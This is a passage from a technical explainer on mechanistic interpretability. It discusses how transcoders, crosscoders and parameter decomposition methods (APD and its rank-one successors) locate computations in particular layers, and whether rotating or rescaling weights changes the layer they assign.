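Readers also disagreed about what makes a description unfaithful. One pointed out that a single MLP could compute the whole Boolean expression, so a one-step description might be acceptable. One of the researchers replied that the purpose is to explain how this particular model works, and this model uses two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only to the extent that they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, as in the last row of the table. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can give the same product for all numbers and still be different methods. A description that assigns a computation to the wrong layer but gets every prediction right is unfaithful only if faithfulness requires matching the model's steps as well as its outputs.

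### Unfaithful units within a single layer

Sparsity can distort how a tool represents a mechanism even when the tool can place it in only one layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a one-layer model that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On random sparse data, the transcoder learned these ReLU units almost exactly.

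Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, appear repeatedly in the data. With 5% repetition, the transcoder learned an additional unit that activated on this input and produced all three outputs at once. The original model processes this input like any other, but the transcoder's sparsity penalty is lower with one active unit than with three.

Ignoring the other coordinates, such a unit could compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write the result to all three outputs. This gives the correct answer for (1, 1, 1), but for (1, 1, 0.5) it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1, 0.5), because each output depends on all three inputs. For the same reason, its derivatives are wrong even at (1, 1, 1).

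Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) of the transcoder and the original layer. This removed the memorizing unit, but some other units remained slightly distorted. Olah notes that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its derivatives, and that matching the Jacobians exactly may be undesirable when a model uses superposition.

The Jacobian is a suitable target because it avoids the ambiguity of the weights. For a ReLU MLP without normalization, it is the sum of rₖwₖ over the active neurons, where rₖ is neuron k's read vector as a column and wₖ is its write vector as a row. Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change this sum.

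Comparing Jacobians would also reveal the shortcut in the Boolean model. When i is active, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount. In the one-step description, no unit takes e as input, so the predicted output of the second MLP wouldn't change.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition methods split the weights of a model into parts that add up to the original weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It writes all the weights θ of a network as a sum of components P₁ + P₂ + …, where each component has an entry for every weight and can therefore cover several layers. Training pursues three goals:

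- The components add up to θ.
- For any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each component is simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and that it uses few of them.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a network that computes xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. Training had spread the functions over neurons in both layers. Most of the components APD found matched a single function and used neurons from both MLPs, though some mixed two functions. This is evidence that training can produce cross-layer superposition, at least in a small network with fewer neurons than functions to compute.

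The method only groups weights from different layers into components. It can't move a computation to another layer, because the components add up to the original weights. In the Boolean model, the weights of neuron i would have to appear in the second layer of some component, which would have to be active whenever i affects the output.

Even this choice favours mechanisms within a single layer, because splitting a mechanism between layers can raise its total rank. If a mechanism reads one direction with 20 neurons in the same layer, its read matrix has rank one. If ten of the neurons are in each of two layers, there are two read matrices of rank one, so the total rank is two. In practice, APD penalizes the singular values raised to a power p between 0 and 1. If the neurons are equally strong, splitting them evenly between two layers multiplies the penalty on the read weights by 2^(1 − p/2),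 which is between 1.41 and 2. Braun and colleagues want a measure of simplicity that ignores how a network divides an algorithm between layers, and they suggest looking for one that does not refer to layers.

### From toy networks to a language model

APD needs a full copy of the weights for every component, which makes it impractical for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For each input, a small learned function estimates how necessary each piece is, and training randomly weakens the unnecessary pieces while requiring the output to stay the same.

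Each piece now belongs to one matrix, and so to one layer. A mechanism that spans layers appears only after researchers group pieces that tend to be active together. In the two-layer network, the method found read weights for each of the 100 functions in both MLPs, and it also worked on a three-layer version that was too difficult for APD. In these tests, however, the researchers already knew which pieces belonged together.

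The methods also gave different results for the write matrix of a one-layer version of the network. APD divided it into about 100 components, one per function. The newer method found 50 pieces that were active together, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey treat the whole matrix as a single component. They attribute APD's result to a poorly chosen setting for the number of active components.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Training weakens unnecessary pieces at random and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage. The method split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, and about 10,000 remained in use. Of these, an average of 205 were necessary for a given token.

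The pieces were usually interpretable on their own, and Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the method they developed for grouping them into larger components. Their main results therefore describe pieces in individual matrices and give little evidence about how often a mechanism spans layers. In attention layers, the pieces typically covered several heads. Several heads can work together on one task even though the symmetries of attention don't allow heads to mix.

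The decomposition reproduces the model's behavior only approximately. The model's loss was 2.71 originally, 2.84 when pieces were randomly weakened as in training, and between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the pieces above various thresholds of importance were kept. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but a 160-step search raised the divergence to 25. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but given this result, the decomposition may miss some interactions.

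### Would rotating or rescaling the weights change the layer?

If we rotate the residual stream by M at every layer, we can multiply the encoders of a crosscoder or cross-layer transcoder by M⁻¹ on the left and its decoders by M on the right. Every unit then has the same activation as before. The lengths of the error vectors and write vectors don't change either, so assigning the units to the same layers gives the same loss.

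A crosscoder can find the same features even if each layer is rotated differently, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer. It identifies a feature by when the feature is active, not by its direction. It could therefore find the same units in a SliceGPT model as in the original, before any coordinates are deleted, even though each block has its own rotation.

Multiplying the whole stream by a number g can change the result of training. If the decoders grow by the same factor, the squared errors grow by g² but the decoder lengths in the sparsity penalty grow only by g, so training may produce more active units. Lindsey and colleagues avoid this by first normalizing each layer's activations. Rotations still have no effect if the normalization divides each layer's activations by a single number, but dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would make the result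 depend on the axes.

Rescaling neurons or mixing coordinates inside attention heads has no effect on crosscoders or cross-layer transcoders trained on the residual stream and MLP outputs, because those activations stay the same. It can affect APD. Doubling a ReLU neuron's read vector and halving its write vector changes the singular values in APD's penalty, so a different grouping may then have a lower penalty. The later parameter decomposition methods use rank-one pieces, which remain rank-one after such changes, and weakening a piece has the same effect on the output as before. These methods therefore depend on scale mainly through the term that compares the sum of the pieces with the original weights.

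| Method | What determines the layer | Rotation of the stream | Rescaling inside blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | The layers whose activations a unit helps reconstruct | No effect | No effect |
| Cross-layer transcoder | For writing, the MLP outputs a unit helps predict; for reading, the layer with the lowest total loss | No effect | No effect |
| APD | The position of the weights; the simplicity penalty influences grouping across layers | No effect | Can change the grouping |
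| Rank-one decomposition | The matrix that contains the piece; later grouping can join layers | No effect | Little effect |

The table describes the loss functions. Training can still end in different solutions for two equivalent models, because the starting weights are random and Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes.

If an exact relocation moved neuron A from layer 1 to layer 2 in the four-coordinate example, its output would first appear in the stream one layer later, and its weights would be in a different matrix. A crosscoder and a parameter decomposition would therefore both place the neuron in layer 2. Neither would show that layer 1 was equally possible. Establishing that requires checking what the blocks in between read and write.
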